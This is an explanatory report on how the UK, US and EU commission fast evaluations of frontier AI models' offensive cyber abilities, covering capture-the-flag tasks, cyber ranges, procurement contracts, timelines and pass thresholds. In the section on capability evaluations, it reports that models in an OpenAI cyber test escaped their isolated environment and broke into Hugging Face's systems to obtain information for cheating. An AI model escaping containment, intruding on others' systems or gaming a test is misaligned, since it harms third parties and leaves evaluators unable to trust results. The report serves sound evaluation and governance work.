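# Short-notice capability evaluations of frontier AI models for governments, including tests of offensive cyber ability

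## What a short-notice commissioned evaluation is

A short-notice commissioned evaluation is a test that a government office orders to find out, within days or a few weeks, what a new AI model can do. The office, called the commissioning body, may do all the work with its own staff or bring in a contractor, an outside organisation that builds the tests, runs them or analyses the results. Governments order such tests for biology and chemistry too, but cyberattacks have become the pressing concern because they can be carried out entirely on computers, without a laboratory or materials. The three most important offices are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office.

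### An agent attacks a test machine

Suppose evaluators set up a computer running an old web application with a known flaw. They put a random string, called the flag, in a file that only the machine's administrator can read. Anyone who can produce the string has almost certainly broken in and read the file. This is a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a format that security specialists have long used for training and contests.

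A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model that acts through a scaffold in a loop, issuing commands and reading the results, is an agent. In this example, the scaffold gives the model the address of the test machine, tells it that a flag exists, and permits it to attack only that machine. The model replies with a command that scans for open services. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, which includes the version number of a web server. The model tries a published exploit for that version, gets an error, corrects a file path and tries again. After dozens of turns, it may have obtained an ordinary user's account, then administrator rights, then the flag, or it may keep trying without making progress until the scaffold stops it.

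The cut-off is usually a token budget, which caps how many tokens the agent may process. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, each about three quarters of an English word. Each run is called an attempt. Evaluators repeat the task because models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A grader decides whether each attempt succeeded. For a CTF, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare the submitted string with the flag; for a written plan, it has to be another model or a person. The scaffold saves every instruction, command and output in a transcript, which a reviewer can later use to check whether the agent broke in as the evaluators intended or found a stray copy of the flag.

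A CTF usually covers a single break-in. Real intrusions take many steps across many machines, so evaluators simulate them in a cyber range, a simulated network that an agent can attack safely. UK AISI links the weaknesses in its ranges into chains that start when the agent already has access to the network. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens. It reached step 17 on average, which indicates how far it usually gets, and finished the whole chain once, which shows that it can succeed.

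### Capability evaluations and their neighbours

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when evaluators help it do its best. This help is called elicitation, and it can be as simple as choosing a suitable prompt. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower.

Safeguard tests, unlike capability tests, measure how well refusal training, classifiers and similar measures stop a model from helping with harmful requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains both kinds. For the capability tests, CAISI ran the American comparison models with their system-level safeguards, such as the classifiers around the model, switched off. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of a set of hard CTFs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%. For the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the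 American models as the public gets them. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten agentic tasks that required it to develop a working exploit, so the first result alone would have greatly overstated its safety.

Refusals could also lower a model's capability scores, because CAISI left every model's refusal training in place for those tests. GLM-5.2 did not refuse exploit development tasks, which suggests that refusal training had little effect on its scores there. A model that refuses more often could score well below its actual ability, which is why evaluators ask developers for versions with fewer safeguards.

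In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno separates whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended from what it can enable somebody to accomplish. A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned. A test meant to measure skill can also reveal a model's conduct by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat.

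A cyber capability evaluation tests how well a model can attack, generally using weaknesses that the evaluators already know because they planted or selected them. An audit examines the company, including whether staff follow the written safety procedures, who can reach the model's weights and who signs off a release. Auditors work from documents and interviews, and a well-run company can pass while it holds a very dangerous model. A penetration test is closer in technique to a capability evaluation and uses the same tools and sometimes the same specialists, but the client asks the testers to break into its own real systems so that it can repair what they find.

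### Who builds the test, who runs it and who sees the result

Contractors enter this work in three ways, which readers often confuse.

In one arrangement, a contractor builds a test and the government runs it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes how Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI models, built DualChem with the US centre. DualChem is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule) made up of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The government chose the subject. The two worked under a research and development agreement, which lets a US agency contribute staff and facilities but not pay its partner, so DualChem is not strictly a purchase, though the division of labour is the same. Scale itself also ran about 30 models on the benchmark. Those scores are the company's findings, not a US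 government assessment, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the analysis and the policy decisions have to be the government's.

In another arrangement, the contractor runs the evaluation on the government's behalf. The EU AI Act expressly allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model for it. The commissioning body still chooses the question, but its staff do not watch the attempts. Their ability to check the answer depends on which transcripts and grading records the contract requires the contractor to hand over.

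In the remaining arrangement, the developer hires the contractor, and the government reads the result. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluation firms as a check on their companies, but the companies can limit those firms' access and do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The testing may be as good as any other, but the government has no say in what the contractor tests, no right to the transcripts and no assurance that it will learn of unfavorable results.

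The published American assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are government-run evaluations and most closely resemble the DualChem pattern. For GLM-5.2, CAISI hosted the open models on its own cloud servers, queried the American ones through commercial interfaces and did the analysis itself. Its tests came from sources including Carnegie Mellon University, New York University, OpenAI and its own staff, and many were public benchmarks. Neither assessment is a contractor's report to a government, so they cannot show how well that kind of evaluation works.

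### The commissioning bodies and their access to models

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It builds its own cyber ranges and tests models before and after release. No UK law requires developers to hand over unreleased models, so AISI depends on voluntary agreements.

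CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It too began as an AI Safety Institute. In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), at about the time of an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). Its model assessments carry the older name, CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

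The centre does this on $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November 2026 it had only an acting director, the Associated Press reported. According to the same report, it had stopped publishing its research, and two unnamed former officials said that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to that office informally. The halt is not total, since the centre helped to write the guidance on AI incidents that ExecutiveGov describes. But in August Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on AI systems, which are the main public evidence of how the US government tests models.

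The centre gets access to models through contracts with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the earliest agreements, which the institute announced in August 2024 and has since renegotiated, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on then-unreleased models, and adds that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original two agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every frontier developer.

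President Trump added a second American route on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gives several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process must include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency determines which models are covered. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

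The order sets a maximum period of thirty days but no minimum. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order does not specify how long the designation takes or what access the government has while it decides. Under a closing clause, none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Congressional Research Service analysts noted that the framework could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. They also noted that the administration had used compulsion elsewhere, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which could influence a developer's choice to volunteer. The White House finalised the framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for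 AI models' hacking powers*).

Unlike the other two, the EU's AI Office has a legal power to demand access. It supervises the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Under Article 92 of the Act, it may evaluate a model if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and it sets the deadline. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office needs a reason to use its power to investigate, so Article 92 does not create a routine check before release.

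### Why the notice is short

Under the voluntary agreements, the developer sets the schedule. Companies keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release, so a version supplied months ahead may differ from the one released, and a version close to the final one arrives late. The developer has commercial reasons to keep its release date and, in Britain and the United States, no general legal duty to delay it if evaluators need more time. Evaluators must leave out any work they have not finished by then, or complete it after release.

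Evaluations of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, have a different deadline. The developers may have no agreement with the government that wants to test their models, so evaluators often start on the day of release. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall them, and anyone who hosts the model can remove its safeguards. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. That left eleven days for findings to reach defenders before anyone could download the model, and UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July. There was no such interval for GLM-5.2. Z.ai published the weights on 16 June, CAISI dated its assessment 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July.

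Some of the delay comes after testing. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat inside the government for months while Commerce Department leaders failed to decide what to do with them. This is one insider's account, but there was also a shorter delay with GLM-5.2, whose assessment was published nine days after the date on it.

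Building the tests takes far longer than any of these windows. Scale and the US centre announced their partnership in February 2025, and its first benchmark, DualChem, came out more than a year and a half later. A commissioning body that orders tests only after a model appears will miss the release, so it has to buy them, or retain a supplier, before it knows which model they will be used on.

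## What governments buy, for how much and how fast

Governments mostly buy tests, or the labour to build them, rather than evaluations of a particular model. The UK has the fullest public record. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) buys for AISI and publishes contract notices that give the supplier, value, dates and procurement procedure, and usually a brief description of the deliverable.

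### The British contracts

The earliest purchase was for AISI's predecessor, the AI Foundation Model Taskforce. DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023) records a £406,100 contract from September 2023 for the security company Trail of Bits to develop structured evaluations of cyber capabilities. It was a direct award, meaning the buyer chose the supplier without inviting rival bids.

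DSIT made two more direct awards on 15 January 2024. Gray Swan AI, a Pittsburgh company, got £128,770 for eight weeks of work on safeguards and on measuring offensive cyber capability (DSIT, 2024). Pattern Labs got £195,434 for cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice, starting on 1 February. In April, DSIT moved the end of the Pattern Labs contract to 25 April and raised its value by half, to £293,151 (DSIT, 2024). Pattern Labs has since changed its name to Irregular (Irregular, *Introducing Frontier AI Security*).

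From mid-2024, DSIT bought most of its tests through a dynamic purchasing system, which is a list of approved suppliers that companies can apply to join. A department sends its requirement to suppliers on the list, they bid in a short competition, and the winner gets an order, called a call-off. DSIT placed at least some of these orders through a list with the reference RM6200, which covers many kinds of AI services and runs from August 2022 to February 2029, according to the Cabinet Office. Suppliers on the list work under standard core terms, so there is less to negotiate for each order.

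Both companies from January 2024 won orders this way. DSIT engaged Gray Swan for £440,000 to build private CTFs that test specific skills, along with longer exercises that simulate an attack from start to finish (DSIT, 2024). Pattern Labs won two contracts that began on the same day. One, "Accessible Cyber Attacks" (£459,000), called for a plan for a comprehensive suite of misuse evaluations, the questions themselves, reasons to believe they were robust, and advice on using them (DSIT, 2024). The other, for £459,875, covered attacks on AI systems and protections against them (DSIT, 2024), so it belongs to safeguard testing.

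DSIT then bought test environments. DSIT (2025) commissioned CTFs from the research organisation Rethink Priorities for £545,000. DSIT (2025) awarded £590,500 to Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking exercises to security staff, for a cyber range that imitates critical national infrastructure. The most expensive single test was a £999,600 range that imitates a company's office network, for which DSIT (2025) gave the supplier's name as "SpecOpsInc", of Seattle. Each range had to come with a working solution to every task, an automatic grader and human baselines.

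Some evaluations need human participants. DSIT commissioned human uplift studies from the research institute RAND Europe for £692,955 (DSIT, 2025). These studies measure how much better people of varying skill perform an attack with a model's help.

Two larger contracts mainly pay for capacity rather than individual tests. DSIT (2025) gave Smarter Society a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations, which AISI hoped would "massively increase" the number of tests in its suite. The sum presumably includes the money for the evaluations. Using an intermediary lets AISI buy many small tests without running a government tender for each. In July 2025, DSIT also hired Rethink Priorities UK as a research and evaluations partner for cyber and autonomous capabilities. It chose from 18 bidders, 13 of them small or medium-sized firms, weighting quality at 70% and price at 20%.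 The contract was worth £5 million, twice the initial estimate, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025).

### Months of preparation for a week of testing

The table gives the dates for the call-offs that concern capability tests. The gap is the number of days from the bid deadline to the start of work.

| Supplier | Purchase | Value | Bids closed | Work began | Gap | Work due to end |
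|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Private CTFs and simulated attacks | £440,000 | 7 May 2024 | 28 June 2024 | 52 | 27 October 2024 |
| Pattern Labs | Misuse evaluations | £459,000 | 5 June 2024 | 17 September 2024 | 104 | 16 June 2025 |
| Rethink Priorities | CTFs | £545,000 | 22 August 2024 | 3 December 2024 | 103 | 30 September 2025 |
| RAND Europe | Human uplift studies | £692,955 | 23 August 2024 | 23 January 2025 | 153 | 22 October 2025 |
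| Hack The Box | Infrastructure range | £590,500 | 4 October 2024 | 2 January 2025 | 90 | 30 June 2025 |
| Smarter Society | Evaluation fund | £2,300,000 | 9 October 2024 | 21 October 2024 | 12 | 31 March 2025 |
| SpecOpsInc | Office-network range | £999,600 | 20 December 2024 | 13 March 2025 | 83 | 30 April 2025 |

The median gap is 90 days, not counting the weeks officials spent writing the requirement and suppliers spent writing bids. For the Hack The Box range, almost nine months passed between the deadline for bids and the planned end of the work. UK AISI and CAISI could report on Kimi K3 within a week of its release only because their ranges already existed.

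Procurement can be delayed before or after a contract is awarded. Hack The Box waited 69 days for an award and another 21 to start. The supplier of the office network had its award after 21 days but then waited 62 days to start. A commissioning body therefore saves little time by choosing a supplier quickly if its security checks, budget approval or staff are not ready.

The office-network contract ran for only seven weeks, at about £20,000 a calendar day. That is very little time to build a realistic network with solutions, grading and human baselines, so the supplier may have adapted something it already had, or the formal dates may cover only part of the work. The evaluation fund's timeline is also unusual. Work started 12 days after bids closed, but DSIT did not publish the notice until a year after that deadline.

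The dates are good enough to show months but not always days. DSIT dated the award of Gray Swan's larger contract 28 August 2024, two months after the work began and nearly three weeks after it published the notice. DSIT's (2024) order form for the Hack The Box range is dated 6 November, five weeks before the award date in the notice. The end dates are only planned dates, and a contract may overrun.

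### The American order

NIST began with a sources-sought notice, which agencies use to find out what companies could do before deciding what to buy. Replies of up to 15 pages were due by 31 January 2025. NIST wanted firms that could build benchmarks, cyber ranges, human baselines or tools for turning existing code into tests. The capabilities to test included finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, phishing, evading detection and carrying out several steps of an attack without human help.

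NIST's notice required respondents to have experience assessing the cyber abilities or risks of frontier models, and technical staff with three to five years in cybersecurity. Experience in testing security products that use AI, or in protecting AI models from attack, did not count. Companies new to government work also had to register as federal suppliers, which NIST warned could take several weeks. The notice did not commit NIST to buying anything.

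Work began on 1 September 2025, seven months after the deadline, on a one-year order to develop evaluation tasks for the cyber capabilities of frontier models. NIST gave the order to Analygence, a small business in Maryland, after receiving two bids. HigherGov (2025), a database of federal contracts, lists the order's maximum value as $2,095,338, about a fifth of the US centre's annual budget. Its subject closely matches the earlier notice, although the record does not link the two. The wait was seven months even though NIST took a shortcut by limiting the competition to small businesses in an existing group of contractors for cybersecurity and privacy support.

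NIST was not obliged to spend the maximum. About a quarter of the way through the year, it had committed $813,700, or 39% of the total. The order had no option to extend it past 31 August 2026.

### The European tender

The European Commission put the preparation of tests and their later use into the same contracts. Its tender for the AI Office, worth €9,080,000 according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, has six lots, which are parts of a tender that different suppliers can win. Five deal with risks:

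- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber offence
- loss of control over AI systems
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way AI systems interact with society

The remaining lot covers the software, cloud infrastructure and methods for running agents on complex benchmarks.

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the same tasks for each of the risk lots, though the scope of each task varies by lot. Contractors hold workshops to define the risks, build evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission, fit public tests into the same framework and write a reporting template. They also brief the AI Office regularly on new models and incidents. They provide complex evaluations "ad hoc and on demand", including uplift studies and red-teaming, in which specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour.

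An even split would give each lot about €1.5 million for several years of work. That is modest, given that DSIT paid almost £1 million for a single range, and complex evaluations could use it up quickly.

The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical lot and is working with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Work began with a meeting in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). The Commission had written its tender before August 2025, so at least five months passed before work on this lot began. It is unclear who holds the cyber lot, which is the most relevant to tests of attack ability.

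### Who pays for a late model or a broken test

Call-off and direct award are ways of choosing a supplier, and they affect how soon work can start. The payment terms determine who bears the cost when something goes wrong.

Under a contract for fixed deliverables, the supplier promises specific products by set dates for an agreed price. AISI's order from RAND Europe for a study of AI in critical infrastructure shows how strict such terms can be. DSIT bought the study under RM6200, like the Hack The Box range, though the study is not a model evaluation. DSIT (2025) set five deliverables between 30 January and 29 June 2026, with a payment for each. It made on-time delivery "of the essence", which in English contract law generally allows the buyer to end a contract over a missed date. DSIT pays nothing extra if it asks for more rounds of redrafting than expected. It also owns the results and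 decides whether to publish them.

For a cyber range, these terms would make the supplier pay for repairs until AISI accepts the work. After that, AISI would be responsible for any fault that appears during a test, unless the contract includes maintenance. This is a serious gap for short-notice work, because a new model is likely to use a range in ways the builder did not try, and the builder's team may have moved on to other work. A commissioning body can close the gap by paying for a few days of support whenever it tests an important model.

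A model's late arrival hardly affects a supplier building a range, who can finish without it. It matters much more to a supplier that must report on the model by a fixed date. That supplier's staff may have nothing to test as the deadline approaches, even though the supplier did not cause the delay. The RAND order allows changes only by mutual agreement and through a formal process, which could take up the days meant for testing. Setting the deadline as a number of days after the evaluators receive working access avoids this problem and leaves the cost of idle staff as the main point to negotiate.

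NIST pays Analygence for labour hours rather than for a finished product. If a model arrives late, NIST can move the team to another task without rewriting the order, but it pays for the hours either way. It also pays for the hours spent on repairs. A standard American clause for commercial contracts, which appears in NASA's *SEWP V Conformed Contract Clause List* (2026), lets the government demand that a contractor redo faulty services "at no increase in contract price", but this protection works best with a fixed price. When the price depends on the hours worked, fixing a broken test usually uses up time that the buyer wanted for new tests, and the maximum value only limits the total loss.

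Pattern Labs' contract on attacks and protections was similarly flexible. The company provided a research team that met an AISI researcher every week. It spent the first month agreeing the scope and then had to deliver reports, code and data continuously, according to PublicTechnology. A team like this can switch to whichever model is available, but AISI carries more of the risk that the output is not useful because it did not specify every item in advance.

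Call-offs can also expose both sides to changes in the budget. The RAND order guarantees no volume of work, and a supplier without guaranteed work has little reason to keep specialists free for a sudden request. In another RM6200 order, which began on 3 December 2024, DSIT cited possible budget constraints and included a clause letting either party leave with one month's notice. The clause protects DSIT from paying for work it can no longer afford, but the supplier could also leave a month before an important release.

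An on-demand service suits short-notice work best. The parties agree the rates, terms and team beforehand, and the buyer places an order when a model appears. Work can start within days if the contract sets a response time and the supplier has people available. The supplier takes on the risk of keeping them available and will charge for it, through a retainer or higher rates. If a model arrives late, the buyer can order later, but it may have to compete with the supplier's other clients for the new dates. At least under the EU lots, the company that builds a test is also responsible for repairing it, which should reduce disputes when a test breaks.

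### The price of a direct award

Direct award is the quickest way to bring in a new supplier. In January 2024, Gray Swan started work 14 days after its award and Pattern Labs after 17. Direct award is still fast under the Procurement Act 2023, which requires the buyer to announce most direct awards before signing. On 7 January 2026, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) announced a centre to develop new tests for AI systems. The parties signed the £10.5 million contract two weeks later, according to Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement*, but it did not start until April. In June, DSIT (2026) announced a short contract for security and delivery support at AISI and published the award six days later. Avella Security was already the supplier, and DSIT wanted no break in the work.

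A call-off can start almost as quickly once the buyer has chosen a winner. DSIT (2026) awarded the RAND infrastructure study on 19 December 2025, and work began on 5 January. A direct award mainly saves the time needed to invite and compare bids.

Buying without competition also leaves the department with no rival price to compare. DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) justifies the Pattern Labs award by stating that only this company could supply the services, "owing to technical reasons". DSIT had used almost the same sentence for Trail of Bits. Both notices list price as the award criterion, but each contract drew only one tender. A different problem arises when the purchase is a check on the buyer itself. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records a direct award of £63,542.92 to SaferAI, a French organisation, for a review of AISI's risk assessment methods. The sum is small,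 but AISI's own department chose the reviewer without competition.

DSIT's claim about Pattern Labs may have been correct in January 2024, when very few companies had tested frontier models for cyber capabilities. But less than five months after the direct award, the department was collecting bids for similar work, which Pattern Labs also won. Gray Swan also received a larger call-off after its direct award. DSIT may have found the best suppliers at the start, but both companies had also learned about AISI's needs through paid work that their rivals hadn't done. By 2025, the £5 million partnership attracted 18 bids. Some of the bidders may not have been capable, but a claim that only one company can do general cyber evaluation work now needs much better evidence.

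Competition also lets a buyer compare conflicts of interest. In 2024, Pattern Labs' website said the company helped AI labs guard against misuse and theft, according to PublicTechnology. Such a specialist may earn money from the developers whose models the government wants it to test. An official with several credible bids can reject a supplier over these ties or demand a separate team, which is much harder with a single supplier and a model due out next week.

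## Agreeing on what the evaluation must answer

Before an evaluation is designed, somebody has to name the decision it will inform. A contract can fix the price, supplier and delivery date without settling what the government wants to know. DSIT, for example, hired Rethink Priorities UK for research and evaluations that will "support key decision-makers" on AI security risks. That purpose is reasonable for a long partnership but too broad to design a test from. When time, computing power or access is limited, France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security recommends that evaluators be clear about which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

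### From a decision to a test

The reasoning starts with the decision and moves to a relevant threat, then to the capability that threat depends on, then to a task that stands in for that capability, and finally to the result that would change the decision.

Suppose a developer will publish the weights of a new model in ten days, and a health ministry has to decide whether to send hospitals an urgent security warning. Hospitals that act on the warning will shut off remote access, reset accounts and take some systems offline, so the ministry can't send one for every new model.

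The threat is a criminal gang that encrypts hospital records and demands a ransom. The gang can already buy stolen staff passwords, but it has few people who can use one ordinary account to take control of the whole network. The capability that matters is therefore doing this without expert help. Writing convincing phishing emails matters much less, because the gang already has a way in.

The task is a cyber range that imitates a hospital's office network. The agent starts with one ordinary user's password and has to gain administrator rights on the server that manages all the accounts. The ministry decides in advance to send the warning if the new model succeeds in at least two of ten attempts and the best model that anyone can already download succeeds in none. The threshold is low because a gang can attack many hospitals and needs only a few successes, but it also allows false alarms.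 If both models had a true success rate of one in ten, the ministry would still send the warning about 9% of the time. It may accept that if a missed warning would be much worse than an unnecessary one.

The evaluation compares the model with an existing one because the warning is about a change in the danger. In a CSIS commentary, Musheno argues that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a real obstacle to causing harm. An evaluation therefore has to account for what the attacker already has.

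Now suppose that the contractor offers 50 private CTFs instead, each with a flaw in a program for the agent to find and exploit. Nobody has published them, the grader makes no mistakes, and the new model solves 80% of the tasks, far more than earlier models. The test is sound, but the ministry learns little from it about this gang, which has a password and may not need a software flaw. A low score could be just as misleading, because a model that is poor at finding flaws may be very good at collecting stored passwords and misusing a network's own administration tools. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is not enough to judge the others.

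Some good tests deliberately exclude the method the hospital gang would use. Irregular designs its vulnerability challenges to isolate the skill of exploiting software, so an agent cannot avoid the flaw by, for example, stealing credentials and logging in as an existing user. Irregular's simulated networks, which require several skills, would be a better match.

A range can also represent the wrong attacker. If the feared attacker is inexperienced, UK AISI recommends writing prompts that reflect this. The ministry can still let the contractor use a strong scaffold, since criminals share tools, but hints about the network's weaknesses would give the agent help that the gang lacks.

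### Turning a capability into a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which somebody has agreed to act. In 2024, UK AISI said it hoped, in the long term, to link a set of evaluations to each threshold and define in advance which results would exceed it.

AI developers have written their own thresholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares those of the forum's members, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the companies ask whether a model could significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or whether it could carry out a whole attack by itself. A model reaches one of Meta's thresholds if it can automate the compromise, from start to finish, of a company-sized network protected according to best practice. OpenAI's "High" level includes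 automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets.

These descriptions do not include a pass mark, so an evaluator still has to decide which protections make a target reasonably hardened, how much human help an attack can involve and still count as automated, and how many successes are enough. The forum acknowledges that its members have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help or a security "best practice". A government that borrows a developer's threshold has to fill in these details, or two careful people could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model crossed the threshold.

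The forum also advises against deciding on the basis of a single evaluation, which is difficult advice to follow at short notice. UK AISI's early plan had three tiers of testing, with a worrying result in one tier triggering the next:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks and add elicitation by hand and some work by outside experts.
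- The most intensive tests can take several weeks and may include studies with human participants.

With ten days, the ministry could finish little more than the automated tests, which UK AISI considered low in accuracy. The plan therefore has to specify what the ministry will do if these tests suggest a dangerous capability and nobody has time to check the result. The ministry might send a provisional warning and correct it later. Without such a rule, if the ministry asked for further testing, the weights would be public before it warned anyone.

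### How the parties reach agreement

The European Commission's contracts include workshops that contractors hold with the AI Office. According to the Commission, these workshops produce a risk model, scenarios and corresponding thresholds, which then inform the evaluations. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk or restrict the availability of a model. A threshold from the cyber workshops could become part of the case for such a request, so the contractor should be ready to defend it to a provider who disagrees.

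NIST took a different approach in its search for American contractors and listed eight areas of capability:

- discovering vulnerabilities in code, web resources or networks
- developing working exploits
- automating social engineering, such as targeted phishing
- automating research and information gathering before or after a break-in
- helping to develop or customise malware and other attack tools
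- helping to obtain or operate infrastructure for attacks
- helping attackers to evade detection
- carrying out several steps of an attack autonomously

A contractor would have to address at least one of these areas. Officials can use the list to see what a test leaves out. The hospital range, for example, would cover the last area and some information gathering, but not phishing. NIST did not name a particular attacker for each area or say which results would cause concern, and it warned that the requirements could change. Officials who start from this list still have to choose an area and explain why it matters for their decision.

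DSIT gave more of this work to its supplier. In the contract "Accessible Cyber Attacks", DSIT (2024) asked Pattern Labs to focus on abilities that would make catastrophic misuse much more likely than it is without AI. The company also had to justify its choice of tests, which lets officials challenge its reasoning before they rely on a score.

In the other Pattern Labs contract, described in DSIT's *AI Specific Attacks and Safeguards* (2024), much of the agreement came through regular conversation. According to PublicTechnology, the first month of scoping had to produce a plan for discovering attacks and delivering results, and the company met an AISI researcher weekly to report progress and get feedback. The contract concerned safeguards, but weekly meetings would also suit capability tests, because a misunderstanding could last only a few days.

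The time between a model's arrival and its release is too short for a month of scoping or a series of workshops. The commissioning body can agree on the threats, capabilities, tasks and provisional thresholds in advance, leaving only the details of the particular model to settle when it arrives.

### What to settle before the first attempt

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* includes defining the objectives in the first of three stages. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more detailed advice. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. The paper advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, state what they exclude, and explain why the chosen tasks represent what they want to measure. The guidance does not formally cover agents,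 though the network considers many of its practices relevant to them.

The table lists six things to settle before testing. Published guidance or contracts support some of them, and others are inferences from how a short evaluation could go wrong.

| Item | What to settle | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, its safeguards, and what happens if the developer supplies a newer one | Inferred. Frontier Model Forum notes that developers test close to release to catch late improvements |
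| Comparison models | The older models or human results that would show a change | Documented. UK AISI compares models with people or other leading models |
| Stopping rule | The number of attempts, the token budget and any reason to stop early | Partly documented. The international guidance recommends balancing the number of trials against cost; a rule for stopping early is inferred |
| Changes to the plan | Who approves a change and who records it | Partly documented. The international guidance covers the record; a named approver is inferred |
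| Drafts | Who reads them, when, and what they may correct | Inferred |
| Publication | Who decides, and whether the contractor may publish if the client does not | Partly documented. DSIT's order from RAND Europe for an infrastructure study gives DSIT the decision; a contractor's right to publish is inferred |

A stopping rule matters because the number of attempts can determine the headline result. If an agent has a 5% chance of completing the range on each attempt, it has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 79% chance in thirty. An official who keeps ordering attempts until one succeeds will almost certainly get a success, and one who stops after a few failures will usually get none. Either ten or thirty attempts may suit a particular purpose, but the official has to choose the number before seeing the results.

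Some changes during testing are unavoidable, such as when a server crashes or the agent misunderstands an instruction. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. For a short evaluation, the client and the contractor should each name someone who can approve changes the same day.

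That person has to distinguish a repair from a new test. Restarting a crashed server restores the test the parties agreed on, but giving the agent an administrator's password would remove the step the hospital ministry wants to measure. After a repair, the contractor should rerun every affected attempt, including successful ones and those by the comparison models. Rerunning only the new model's failures would give it extra chances to succeed.

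### Agreeing on the question but not the answer

The client is entitled to a say in which threat to study and what evidence it needs, but once testing begins, it should not negotiate over whether the model succeeded. CAISI commits to its benchmarks in advance, which protects against one version of this problem, where evaluators choose the tests after seeing the scores.

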